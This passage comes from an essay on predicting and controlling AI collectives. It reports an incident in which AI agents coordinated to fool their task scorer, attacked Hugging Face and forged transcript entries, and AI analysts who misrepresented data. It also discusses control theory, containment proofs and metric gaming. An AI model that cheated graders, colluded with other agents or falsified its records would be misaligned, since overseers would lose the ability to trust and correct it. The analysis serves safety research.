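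Wijk and colleagues found that the attack grew out of a larger project. Most of the agents on the board wanted to be marked as passing impossible tasks and had concluded they needed to fool the program that scored them. They hoped to find information about this program at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. So the July explanation was incomplete rather than false. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

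No single agent decided for the whole group to attack. One asked the others for help getting access to a dataset, another reported an early success, and a third posted an alert and set up a place to organise the work. Participation then rose within hours from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. Scouts recruit each other to a nest site in much the same way. Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help them, and expected to find something useful to share.

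Unlike bees, the agents also wrote down their reasons. Some agreed to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result, and one of them reasoned: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't see how the answer is scored, but it can arrange for the others to find out. The investigators concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, however long it ran.

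### What the agents got wrong about themselves

The agents understood parts of their own situation worse than the investigators did. According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the investigation, within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. They didn't rely on it because they had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check the transcripts, so the agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist. Any of them could have passed by submitting the string it already had.

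The agent that started the message board also misunderstood what it had done. When other agents suddenly arrived, its reasoning shows that it thought they had all happened to discover messaging at the same moment. The investigators could see from the transcripts that the others had found its messages and copied the idea.

These mistakes support the argument from the bees. People with the right records can understand a collective better than its members do, even when its members are capable AI models. But the agents' main aim, passing a test, was easy to understand. If the grid operator's planner relied on an unfamiliar idea about electricity, the operator's engineers might trace the idea from one agent to the next without understanding it.

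### What messages leave out

The messages were much harder to read than ordinary English. The first one on the main board was a string of capital letters and abbreviations that ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". In it, the agent said roughly that the weakness it was supposed to use led nowhere, and asked for suggestions. Other agents often understood such messages at once, even when the messages seemed to contain too little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks. If so, part of a message's meaning depended on background that the agents shared and did not write down.

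The investigators misread some of the board. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They corrected the mistake after OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts. The messages alone might have misled them, so following the collective depended on also being able to read its members' chains of thought.

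The records also had gaps. Agents sent a small share of their messages by other routes, and most transcripts left out a little of what the agent had done. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when they happened. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries that agents had made to test ways of deceiving the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious ones, but couldn't rule out better forgeries. Unlike bees filmed by a biologist, these agents were learning to change the record that people later used to study them.

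The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time on 12 July, or why some thought Hugging Face might host the programs they were trying to break into. They also didn't try to establish how training had produced this behaviour, a question OpenAI had left outside the investigation. According to The Decoder, METR had said earlier that a full inquiry including such causes could take weeks or months.

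### Understanding that comes too late

Readable messages help only if somebody reads them and recognises what they mean. The group went from its first message on the main board to the attack in less than three days, but the detailed explanation appeared more than six weeks later. OpenAI's technical report says that in May, agents had already used the same internal system to communicate in unexpected ways. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

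To read so much in six days, the investigators spent about $400,000 in computing credits on AI analysts, which often managed trees of further agents. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, when one agent described a malicious code change in harmless-sounding terms, the analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive.

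The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. To study one collective from outside, the investigators came to rely on another whose work they couldn't fully follow, much as a person at the top of the tree of ten-minute steps relies on assistants. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. In an account that The Code reproduces, one investigator says that the investigators could map out the overall story, but expects such work to get harder.

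## Whether its behaviour can be predicted without following its reasoning

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR's investigators worked out what the agents had done, but the grid operator wants to know in advance what its planner will do. People often predict the behaviour of things whose inner workings they can't follow, such as a cat or a rival firm. It is less clear whether they could predict something much cleverer than themselves.

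### A wall across the future

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge first met this problem when he wanted to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned the idea down. According to Arbital's page *Vingean uncertainty*, his letter said "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else". An author would have to be as clever as such a character to know exactly what the character would think of next.

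In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied the same idea to forecasting. He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and thought people's models of the world would then stop working. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". In one of the routes he described, large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, forming a collective.

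Vinge still made predictions about what would happen after superhuman intelligence arrived. He expected progress to become much faster, because better minds would design better minds, and he thought a strongly superhuman mind would probably consist of many parts, some of them very competent. These predictions may be wrong, but he evidently thought people could foresee some things.

A system can be too complex to explain and still behave predictably. Hillis couldn't explain his evolved sorting program, but he could predict that it would return any list in the right order. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who tried to evolve artificial brains in hardware in the 1990s, was pessimistic because he expected engineers to evolve superintelligent minds too, and thought the results would be too complex for anyone to foresee how they would behave, including how they would treat people. His argument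 is stronger for behaviour that nobody tested during selection, which for the planner includes how it treats the villages.

### A proof by contradiction

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) tries to prove that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. The argument is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would therefore be as intelligent as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

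The argument is convincing for chess. If you could always predict which move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves in order to build a program that played better than they did.

But the proof only rules out predicting *every* decision. Even a beginner can predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen, and someone who predicts 95% of its moves may still lose every game because of the other 5%. The proof also assumes that the person works unaided. An engineer could find the next move by running an identical copy of the program, without getting any better at chess. The grid operator can likewise run the planner on a simulated network, though the planner may act differently on the real one.

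Yampolskiy himself says people can still make statistical predictions that are better than chance. He concludes that people can make AI safer, but that it will never be 100% safe.

He also suggests using the difference in intelligence between a system and a person to estimate how much the system will surprise that person. This can't be right in general, since dice have no intelligence and nobody can predict how they will land. A grandmaster may also find a beginner's moves harder to guess than another grandmaster's.

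### Foreseeing the result without the moves

In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed an answer to Vinge's problem. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict whether she will turn left or right at the next junction, but you can predict that you will end up at the airport. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's description of this as a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

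Chess ratings put a number on such a prediction. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player whose rating is $d$ points above her opponent's has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 200 points raises the expected score to about 0.76. With a lead of 800 points, $10^{-800/400}$ is 0.01, so the expected score is $1/1.01$, or about 0.99. A club player rated 2,000 who plays a hundred games against a world-class player rated 2,800 should therefore expect to score about one point. He can predict this even though he can't reliably predict her next move, which he could do only if he could play as she does.

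The formula uses only the two players' ratings, which come from earlier results, and no information about their moves. Players with ratings this far apart rarely meet in serious games, so the figure of 0.99 is partly an extrapolation, but few people would expect the club player to win.

*Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue to show that we don't predict the result of a game by predicting its moves. Suppose that in every position you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

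Say you always give a total of 10% to moves that look like blunders. The chance that RandomBlue plays 40 moves without choosing one of them is

$$0.9^{40} \approx 0.015$$

so it will almost certainly ruin its position. Deep Blue will also make some of these moves. But it chooses a move because it has calculated that the move is good, so when it surprises you, you have probably misjudged the position. You expect it to win because you know what it is trying to do and that it is good at it.

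### What the forecaster must know about the goal

If the stronger player has taken a bribe to lose, the formula gives the wrong answer. She will lose about as reliably as she used to win, and the club player still won't be able to predict her next move. So the forecaster has to know the player's goal as well as her skill, and if he has the goal wrong, his forecast will be worse the more skilled she is.

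Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program, but the grid operator knows only which score it used to select its planner. A planner that scores well may not serve the purpose behind the score. An engineer who believes that the planner is trying to prevent outages will predict that fewer houses will lose power. If she realises that it is trying to lower the number of *recorded* outages, she might predict that it will look for places where the meters don't report. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would likewise have surprised anyone who thought their only goal was to complete the task they had been given.

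This kind of prediction works even for systems that aren't very intelligent. If you set a thermostat to 20 degrees, you can predict tomorrow's room temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many guests you have. But you need to know that the heater is strong enough and that the dial is labelled correctly.

People can predict a little of a system's behaviour even if they don't know its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* describes finding an alien machine full of superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Similarly, a system with almost any goal has reasons to acquire resources, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. The engineers could therefore predict that an ambitious planner would try to get more computing power, but not when or how.

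The engineers can also rule some things out. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argued that the laws of physics would still exclude many possibilities after machines had overtaken people. No plan can deliver more electricity than the power stations generate, however clever the planner is. But the engineers can't list everything that physics allows. A planner told to prevent overloads might write messages so persuasive that customers use less power, which an engineer thinking about switches might never have considered. Human psychology is a standard example of a subject too rich for people to anticipate every strategy.

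### Approving a successor

The planner might also replace its own agents with better ones. If an old agent could foresee all of the new agent's choices, it would gain little from the replacement, so it has to approve the new agent on general grounds. Deep Blue's programmers did this when they concluded from its design that it would try to win. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent that acts only on mathematical proofs could approve a successor this way, and they found that a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 was an obstacle.

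Suppose an agent never opens a switch until it has proved from its axioms that the hospital will keep power. It wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but has more time to look for proofs. The old agent doesn't know which switches its successor will open, but it would like to reason that each choice will be safe because the successor will have proved it safe.

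This last step assumes that whatever the axioms prove is true, and the agent can't prove that about its own axioms. Let $S$ be any statement, and let $\Box S$ mean that the axioms prove $S$. Löb's theorem says:

$$\text{if the axioms prove } (\Box S \rightarrow S), \text{ then they prove } S$$

Let $S$ be the statement "opening switch 7 keeps the hospital supplied", and suppose that it is false. If the agent could prove that its axioms prove only true statements, it could prove that if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true ($\Box S \rightarrow S$). By Löb's theorem it could then prove $S$, and it would open the switch and cut off the hospital. An agent whose axioms prove only true statements therefore can't prove that they do. It can prove $\Box S \rightarrow S$ only when it can already prove $S$, so this reasoning lets it approve only the choices that it could have proved safe itself.

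One way round this is to give the old agent an extra axiom stating that the original axioms are reliable. It can then approve a successor that uses the original axioms, but not one that also has the extra axiom. If an agent starts with five such axioms, each stating that the original axioms and any earlier extra ones are reliable, every successor has one fewer than the agent it replaces. The fifth successor has none left, so it can't approve a successor like itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid this loss, but the methods had other drawbacks.

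In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed this work and granted that real agents are unlikely to act on formal proofs alone. They studied agents that do because proof was the best formal model they had of reasoning about a mind without foreseeing its choices. The grid operator can still approve a planner by relying on tests and past results. But the obstacle shows how hard it is to get certainty from a design, even when both agents have the same goal and follow the same rule.

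### Patterns and events

The forecasts so far have been about a single mind with a goal, but a thousand agents may have no common goal. Hayek discussed predicting such systems in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), where he distinguished predicting a *pattern* from predicting a particular *event*. We can't use the theory of evolution to predict which species will exist in a million years, because nobody could collect all the facts needed, but the theory does rule out some things, such as horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings.

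Hayek accepted that such a theory is harder to refute than one that predicts particular events, because it rules out fewer outcomes. He still thought it useful and testable. The grid operator might predict that agents will use a crowded line less if they have to pay for it, without being able to predict which agent will use it at five o'clock.

Something similar happens in simple computer models. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on cellular automata, the family of models that includes the Game of Life. For some of these, nobody can find the exact state of every cell faster than by running the whole grid. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that people can still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of them by ignoring small details.

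Whether a pattern is enough depends on what it is used for. If the operator knows that about three transformers will fail each year, it can keep three spares. But that figure isn't enough for a hospital that wants to know whether its own transformer will fail tonight.

### Predicting how well a group will do

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the performance of groups of agents from measurable facts about the models and the tasks. They tested nine models from three companies on six sets of tasks, which included financial analysis, web research and programming. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group. In an *independent* group, the agents never communicated and a program joined their answers together. A *centralised* group had a coordinator, a *decentralised* group let its members debate, and a *hybrid* group combined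 the two. They tested 260 configurations in total, with a few combinations missing because one company had withdrawn a model.

The results varied widely. On financial analysis, centralised groups raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, independent groups lowered the average from 56.8% to 17.0%. To make a wall there, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Since all the arrangements had the same total budget, talking used up budget that the agents needed for the work.

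Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation with 20 parameters to the scores. They measured the accuracy of its predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 if the equation does no better than always guessing the average. On configurations left out of the fitting, the equation had an $R^2$ of 0.373. A much simpler equation, which used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360. Kim and colleagues say that their measures of how the agents coordinated substantially improve the predictions, but a gain of 0.013 is tiny, especially as the result varied by about 0.17 between rounds of testing.

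The equation was much better at choosing between arrangements. It picked the best one for 87% of the configurations it hadn't seen, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule based on ability alone. But it struggled to predict the actual scores on a set of tasks that it had never seen. It also failed to choose correctly for three newer models that Kim and colleagues tested on web research, as these scores (in per cent) show:

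| Arrangement | Predicted for all three | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.1 | 45 | 36 | 34 |
| Independent | 41.3 | 35 | 40 | 36 |
| Centralised | 48.0 | 48 | 44 | 48 |
| Decentralised | 49.6 | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| Hybrid | 56.0 | 39 | 44 | 40 |

The equation gave the same predictions for all three models because they had the same score for general ability. It ranked the hybrid group first each time, but another arrangement always did better, so an operator who relied on the ranking would have chosen the wrong arrangement for every model. The forecasts for centralised groups were good, and the average error for groups was only about six percentage points. But the test was small, with three models and one set of tasks.

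The best-supported finding, a pattern in Hayek's sense, is that adding agents tends to bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The best size for a group is harder to determine. Kim and colleagues found that one model did best with seven agents, while a stronger model peaked with fewer when its agents debated. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that groups building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Token use doesn't measure quality, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but in each case adding agents helped at first and later stopped helping.

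None of these groups resembles the planner. The largest that Kim and colleagues tested had nine agents, and the average budget was 4,800 tokens per attempt, which is only a few pages of text. They also fitted a formula for how the number of turns of reasoning, $T$, grows with the number of agents, $n$:

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

This gives about 157 turns for ten agents and about 400,000 for a thousand. The second figure is my own extrapolation, and I wouldn't trust it, because people building a group of a thousand would presumably organise it better. Kim and colleagues leave open whether much larger groups would develop useful specialisations or be slowed down by communication.

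### When each member is predictable

A forecaster who knows every agent's goal may still be wrong about what the group will do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In the grid operator's case, two agents trying to prevent an overload might send power down the same spare line and overload that instead. Agents responsible for different regions might compete for the same transformers. Agents assigned to check each other's work might learn to approve everything.

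*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely. Members may have unequal information or find it hard to make believable promises. In the group as a whole, reactions can run away, effects can spread through the network, and goals or abilities can appear that no member has by itself. The other two factors are selection pressures, which can favour harmful behaviour, and new kinds of security weakness. An operator can use the list to decide what to look for, but it doesn't give the likelihood of any of these failures in a particular group.

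Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, says that several AIs are harder to make safe than one. Bostrom disagrees. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, he thought that if many independent superintelligences competed, economics would predict some of their behaviour. Economists can predict some things about a market that they couldn't predict about a single trader, for example that a shortage usually raises prices. But to make such predictions, economists need to know how strongly the superintelligences compete, and clever ones may find a way to stop competing.

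*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* includes a case study of German petrol stations, many of which began to let fairly simple software set their prices from about 2017. Stephanie Assad and her colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both had adopted such software, but not if only one had. An economist who knew that each owner wanted more profit could have predicted, without following the programs' reasoning, that prices might rise in some of these places. Two programs that respond quickly to each other's prices can both learn that undercutting doesn't pay. The economist couldn't have said which places would be affected, but a regulator could have started checking margins anyway.

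## Whether it can be controlled without being understood

A regulator who finds that petrol stations' margins have risen can fine the owners or ban the software. The grid operator could likewise reject a plan or switch off its planner. But both need some way to tell when to act, and they have to act in time.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may eventually be able to understand how any machine they build behaves. But he worried that they might understand it only after the machine had finished, when their criticism could no longer change anything, just as a driver with perfect brakes will still hit a wall if he reacts too slowly.

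One of Wiener's examples was a program that played draughts (checkers). It studied past games to decide how much weight to give each feature of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat its programmer. He thought that such machines had escaped their maker's fully effective control. This is a weak example, because the programmer could lose every game and still switch the computer off.

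Wiener's better comparison is with locomotor ataxia, a disease whose patients have healthy muscles but fall over because they can't feel where their limbs are. An operator with a working off switch may be just as helpless without a way to know when to use it. Wiener imagined the owner of a bottle factory who sets his machines to produce as much as possible. Unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped the machines six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

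Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. In the part of his reply reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless it malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's fears as "largely unjustified".

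Samuel was right that computers aren't haunted, but the bottle factory can ruin its owner without having a will, just by doing exactly what he told it to do. Subsidiary intentions can cause the same trouble, since moving outages to villages without working meters follows logically from an instruction to lower recorded outages. Samuel's reply also leaves out timing, which was Wiener's main point. The July attack on Hugging Face fits Wiener's account, because investigators explained it in detail only weeks after it was over. The fears that hadn't come true by 1981 concerned machines far more capable than any that existed then.

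Sometimes people can slow the machine down. If the grid operator makes 100 of the planner's changes a day and measures the results, the whole plan takes 400 days, and the engineers can stop at the first sign of trouble. This works for faults that appear quickly, but a change that causes trouble only in a severe heatwave might go unnoticed for years. Wiener pointed out that a mismatch of speeds causes problems whichever side is faster. His example was science, which moves so slowly that each scientist sees only a small part of it.

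### How many responses a controller needs

Even a controller that acts in time may have too few ways to respond. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) derives the minimum number it needs.

Suppose a fault can raise a town's voltage by any whole number of volts from 0 to 7, all equally likely. A controller sees the fault and can then lower the voltage by 0, 2, 4 or 6 volts. Its best policy always leaves the voltage either exactly right or 1 volt too high. For example, if the fault adds 5 volts, the controller takes off 4.

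No other policy, and no other choice of four responses, could reduce these two outcomes to one. Each response produces a given result for only one fault. For example, taking off 4 volts gives the right voltage only if the fault added 4. Four responses can therefore produce the same result for at most four of the eight faults, and the other four faults must produce other results.

Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*, where variety is the number of different possibilities. If you measure variety in bits, the rule becomes a subtraction:

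$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{responses}}$$

Eight disturbances amount to 3 bits of variety and four responses to 2 bits, so at least 1 bit, or two outcomes, remains. The controller would need eight responses to hold the voltage exactly right every time.

As Ashby noted, the law does not rest on experiment, so no invention can overturn it. It only describes how outcomes can fit into a table with one row for each disturbance and one column for each response. Ashby concluded from the law that Hitler's control over Germany, which people called total, amounted to only one man's power. He added that this claim still had to be tested.

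Dyson states a stronger form of the law, that any effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. If that were true, no person could control a superintelligent collective, and probably no government could either. He reaches a similar conclusion about provably "good" AI, which he calls a myth.

### What a controller can ignore

The stronger form is false in general. In Ashby's own account, a regulator only has to keep the outcome within an acceptable range, not hold it constant. If the town's appliances can tolerate up to 3 excess volts, a controller that can subtract either 0 or 4 volts can handle all eight faults.

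Some protection also works without any response. Ashby contrasted a fencer, who has to watch his opponent and meet each thrust with the right parry, with a tortoise, whose shell stops most blows and bites without the tortoise having to identify them. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term $K$ for such buffering:

$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{responses}} - K$$

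It points out that the popular version of the law omits $K$. A bacterium copes with a complicated environment even though it can only speed up or slow down its random movements. A fuse protects a power network much as a shell protects a tortoise. It melts when the current is too high, no matter what caused the overload or how intelligent the cause was.

The most useful exception for the grid operator comes from an assumption in Ashby's proof. He excluded tables in which one response gives the same outcome for several disturbances, because they make the controller's job too easy. The planner's 40,000 changes amount to 40,000 bits of variety. Engineers who could accept or reject 1,000 of the changes individually would have 1,000 bits. If every possible plan needed its own correction, at least 39,000 bits would remain uncontrolled. But the engineers can respond to every bad plan in the same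 way, by rejecting it and leaving the network as it was.

A veto needs very little variety, but it has to take effect whatever the planner does, which is harder to arrange if the planner is clever and already runs part of the network. The operator also has to know which plans to reject, because rejecting all of them would be safe but would make the planner useless.

People can also get a regulator to do the matching for them. Someone who sets a thermostat picks one temperature out of perhaps twenty, and the thermostat adjusts the heating as the weather changes. Ashby showed that if a regulator is perfect, whoever sets its target completely controls the outcome. An operator might therefore choose only what to protect and use other AI systems to keep the planner in check. But the operator then has to be able to trust those systems, and the same question arises about them.

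### Regulators and firms

Governments have long controlled firms they don't understand in detail. An inspector who tests the river downstream of a chemical plant can limit pollution without knowing how the plant makes its dyes. In Ashby's terms, she ignores nearly all of the firm's variety and responds only to the part that affects the river.

Ashby thought that anyone who regulates a very large system has to make this sort of choice, because a regulator's capacity sets an absolute limit on how much it can control. An ecologist may be able to contain outbreaks of a disease or slow its spread into new areas, but not both. The operator might likewise protect hospitals and prevent overloads, and let the planner decide which substation gets a new transformer. The market rules that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agents depend on the same idea.

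The approach fails when the list of quantities to watch omits an important one. In the summer of 2007, the British bank Northern Rock had more capital than the rules required. Capital was a sensible thing to watch, but the bank also depended on borrowing from other institutions, which the rules hardly took into account. That borrowing dried up in August, and in September depositors queued in the street to withdraw their savings.

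After such a failure, a government can add the missing item to its list, as many did with banks' funding. It usually gets that chance because a bank can do only limited damage, and because bankers think at about the same speed as their regulators and can go to prison. A superintelligent collective might find many new ways to cause harm before anyone had added the first to the list. So the reply to Dyson is mathematically correct, but it is reassuring only if people can say in advance what they care about and measure it.

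### Whether a good controller must contain a model

Dyson's conclusion might still follow if controlling a system requires a model of it. Conant and Ashby (1970) seemed to prove this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They wrote that their theorem made model-building, which had been optional for designers, "compulsory".

In their setup, the state of the system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcomes as uniform as possible, which Conant and Ashby measured by their entropy:

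$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of outcome $k$. If the same outcome always occurs, $H$ is zero. For the voltage controller, whose two outcomes are equally likely, $H$ is 1 bit. The theorem is that, among the regulators that make the entropy $H$ as low as possible, the *simplest* always gives the same response to the same state of the system.

To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes meets the same fault with one response and sometimes with another, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by shifting towards the response that leads to the more common outcome, so it wasn't the best regulator. All of the best regulator's responses to a given fault must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can keep one and drop the rest.

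This result is much weaker than the title. The "model" is only a rule that assigns a response to each state of the system. The voltage controller counts as a model of the faults, even though it treats faults of 4 and 5 volts alike and contains no picture of the network. Conant and Ashby also conceded that "every" goes too far, because some regulators are just as good without being models, though they dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex". One example is a controller that tosses a coin to choose between two switches that would restore the supply equally well.

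In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth asked when a controller would need a model in a fuller sense. His controller has to store evidence about a system in memory before it learns which task it will face. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the memory must preserve everything the evidence implies about how likely each state of the system is. An engineer who may have to deal with any problem on the network can't discard evidence that she could safely forget if she only ever had to guard the hospital's line.

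Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, but they had to change what "having a model" means. They count a regulator as good if it can keep the situation acceptable forever from at least one starting point. An outside observer can always describe such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them from its observations much as a careful reasoner would. The proof covers only systems that change in steps and involve no chance.

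The beliefs may be trivial, though. A doorstop keeps a door open, so an observer can credit it with a belief about the door, but the belief never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects has beliefs that do change, and she couldn't solve the case without them. Because of examples like the doorstop, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin with a model.

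None of these theorems shows that the operator must understand its planner. A lock that physically prevents anyone from opening the hospital's switch works without any knowledge of the planner. But an engineer who wants to notice that the planner has started persuading customers to use less power has to understand something about what the planner is doing. The more kinds of harm the operator wants to prevent, and the less it knows about them beforehand, the closer it comes to needing a full model of the planner, as the controller does in Wentworth's case.

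### A proof that no checker can judge every program

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no checker can tell in advance, for every program, whether running it would cause harm. Such a checker would make a veto easy to use.

The proof starts by assuming that such a checker exists. Now take any program `T`, seal it off so that it can't hurt anyone while it runs, and write this:

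```
program suspect:
    run T
    harm people
```

`suspect` reaches its second line, and harms somebody, if and only if `T` stops. So a checker that could always tell whether `suspect` was harmful could also tell whether `T` ever stops, whatever `T` is. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligence might be able to run any program, so containing it completely would require judging any program.

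The theorem is sound, but it concerns a checker that is right about *every* program, and the operator has only one planner to judge. Some programs, such as one that prints "hello", are easy to recognize as harmless. The checker could answer "not sure" about others, and the operator could refuse to run them. The proof does not rule out a checker that never approves a harmful program but rejects many harmless ones. The open question is whether any superintelligent planner would pass such a checker.

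A deadline also changes the problem, because you can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour. The operator's agents had a week, so what they would do in that week isn't undecidable in Turing's sense, though it may still be infeasible to work out in practice. A controller that reads just 300 on-off signals could face $2^{300}$ situations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof can sometimes cover enormous numbers of situations at once, but somebody has to find it. The checker would also need a precise definition of harm and a good model of the world in which the program acts, both of which the theorem assumes.

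### Building only what can be checked

Gabriel Melo and colleagues, in *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025), accept that no one can check an arbitrary AI system after building it. They base this on Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result and implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether its outputs have a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. They propose building AI systems from a limited set of operations already proved safe, and guaranteeing that every system stops after a finite number of steps.

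Programmers already do something similar on a small scale when they limit how many times a program can repeat a step. "Repeat until the plan is good enough" might run for ever, but "repeat at most 1,000 times" can't. Such limits rule out some programs but let programmers prove more about the ones that remain.

The guarantee of stopping is sensible and fairly easy to implement, but it achieves much less than the title suggests. Language models already stop when they reach a maximum length, and that doesn't make their answers safe. A planner can cut off a hospital's power well before the planner is due to stop, and the power will stay off afterward.

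The plan to combine safe operations has a different weakness, because operations that are safe alone can be dangerous together. If two lines supply the hospital, opening either one is harmless, but opening both cuts off the power. Somebody therefore has to prove that safe operations remain safe in every combination, which is most of the original problem. Developers also don't build today's models from operations with known meanings, because training sets the parameters. Melo and colleagues are thus proposing to return to blueprint design, which nobody has shown can produce a system as capable as those produced by selection.

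Stopping is also harder to guarantee in a collective. Each agent in the July attack stopped once it had submitted its answer, but the project continued because other agents kept working on it. A step limit would therefore have to cover the whole group, including any agents that its members start later.

### Yampolskiy's wider claim

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy draws partly on limits like these to argue that people can't fully control advanced AI, though he accepts that they can fully control simple systems. He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He observes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in a solution, and that no one has done this for the control of AI.

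Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a self-driving car. If the passenger tells it to stop, a car under explicit control stops at once, even on a motorway. A car under implicit control waits until it can pull over safely. An aligned car infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next services. A car under delegated control doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because it predicts that exercise would be good for him. With each step the passenger gets better service but gives up more control, and under delegated control the car makes his decisions for him.

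He argues that explicit control can't be consistent, because nobody can obey the order "Disobey!". This argument resembles the one about the program `contrary` and is just as narrow. Soldiers can't obey that order either, but armies can still command them. The grid operator needs its planner to obey a few important instructions and has no reason to give it paradoxical ones.

His more serious claim is that partial control isn't enough, because where human extinction is possible there is "no such thing as partial safety". Some arithmetic supports him. If a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance that it causes none in 50 years is

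$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

so a risk that looks small in any one year becomes large over a lifetime. But the same calculation shows why partial safety matters. If people could reduce the yearly risk to 0.01%, the chance of getting through the 50 years would rise to 99.5%. That isn't perfect safety, but most people would care a great deal about the difference.

Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yudkowsky distinguishes proven impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy says he is looking for proofs. The proofs discussed above rule out perfect checkers, as well as controllers with too few responses, but they leave open whether people could keep a particular superintelligence within limits they chose before building it.

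### What people conclude about building it

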